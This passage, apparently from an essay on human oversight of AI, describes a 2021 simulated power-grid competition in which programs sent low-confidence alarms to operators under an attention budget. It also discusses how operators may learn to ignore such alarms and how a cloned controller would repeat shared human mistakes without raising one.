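An AI can also help operators calibrate their trust by warning them when its confidence is low. Marot, Donnot and colleagues included such warnings in a 2021 competition in which programs ran a simulated power grid. Each program could send an alarm when it had low confidence in its actions and identify the part of the grid where it predicted trouble.

Too many alarms would wear the operator out, so the designers gave each program an attention budget. Each alarm uses one unit, and the budget recovers by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. A program that has used its whole budget must wait 16 hours before it can send another alarm. An alarm counts only if the program sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid failed. The ideal is 35 minutes, which leaves the operator time to study the problem. A program loses 200 points if the grid fails without a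 valid alarm and earns 100 if it gets through a scenario without failure.

The best program completed 16 of 24 week-long scenarios and gave a valid alarm in five of the eight it failed. In the other three, its warning came too late. Failures of this kind often followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line. The programs also often named the wrong area. Marot and colleagues conclude that the programs cannot yet be considered trustworthy enough.

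The competition modelled the operator as a budget, so it did not test how people would respond. The best program sent about 0.63 alarms a day. At that rate, it would have sent about 70 alarms with no failure afterwards in the 16 weeks it completed, compared with five valid alarms before failures. Some of the 70 may have been reasonable warnings of dangers the program then avoided, but an operator might still learn to ignore them. Only an experiment with real operators could show whether the alarms improve calibration.

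Such alarms would be most useful for an imitator in unfamiliar situations, where it has few recordings to go on, and much less useful against bad habits that controllers share. If nearly every controller in the archive makes the same mistake in a certain conflict, the clone will assign that action a probability close to 1. It will then propose the mistake without sending an alarm, and the controller will probably agree.
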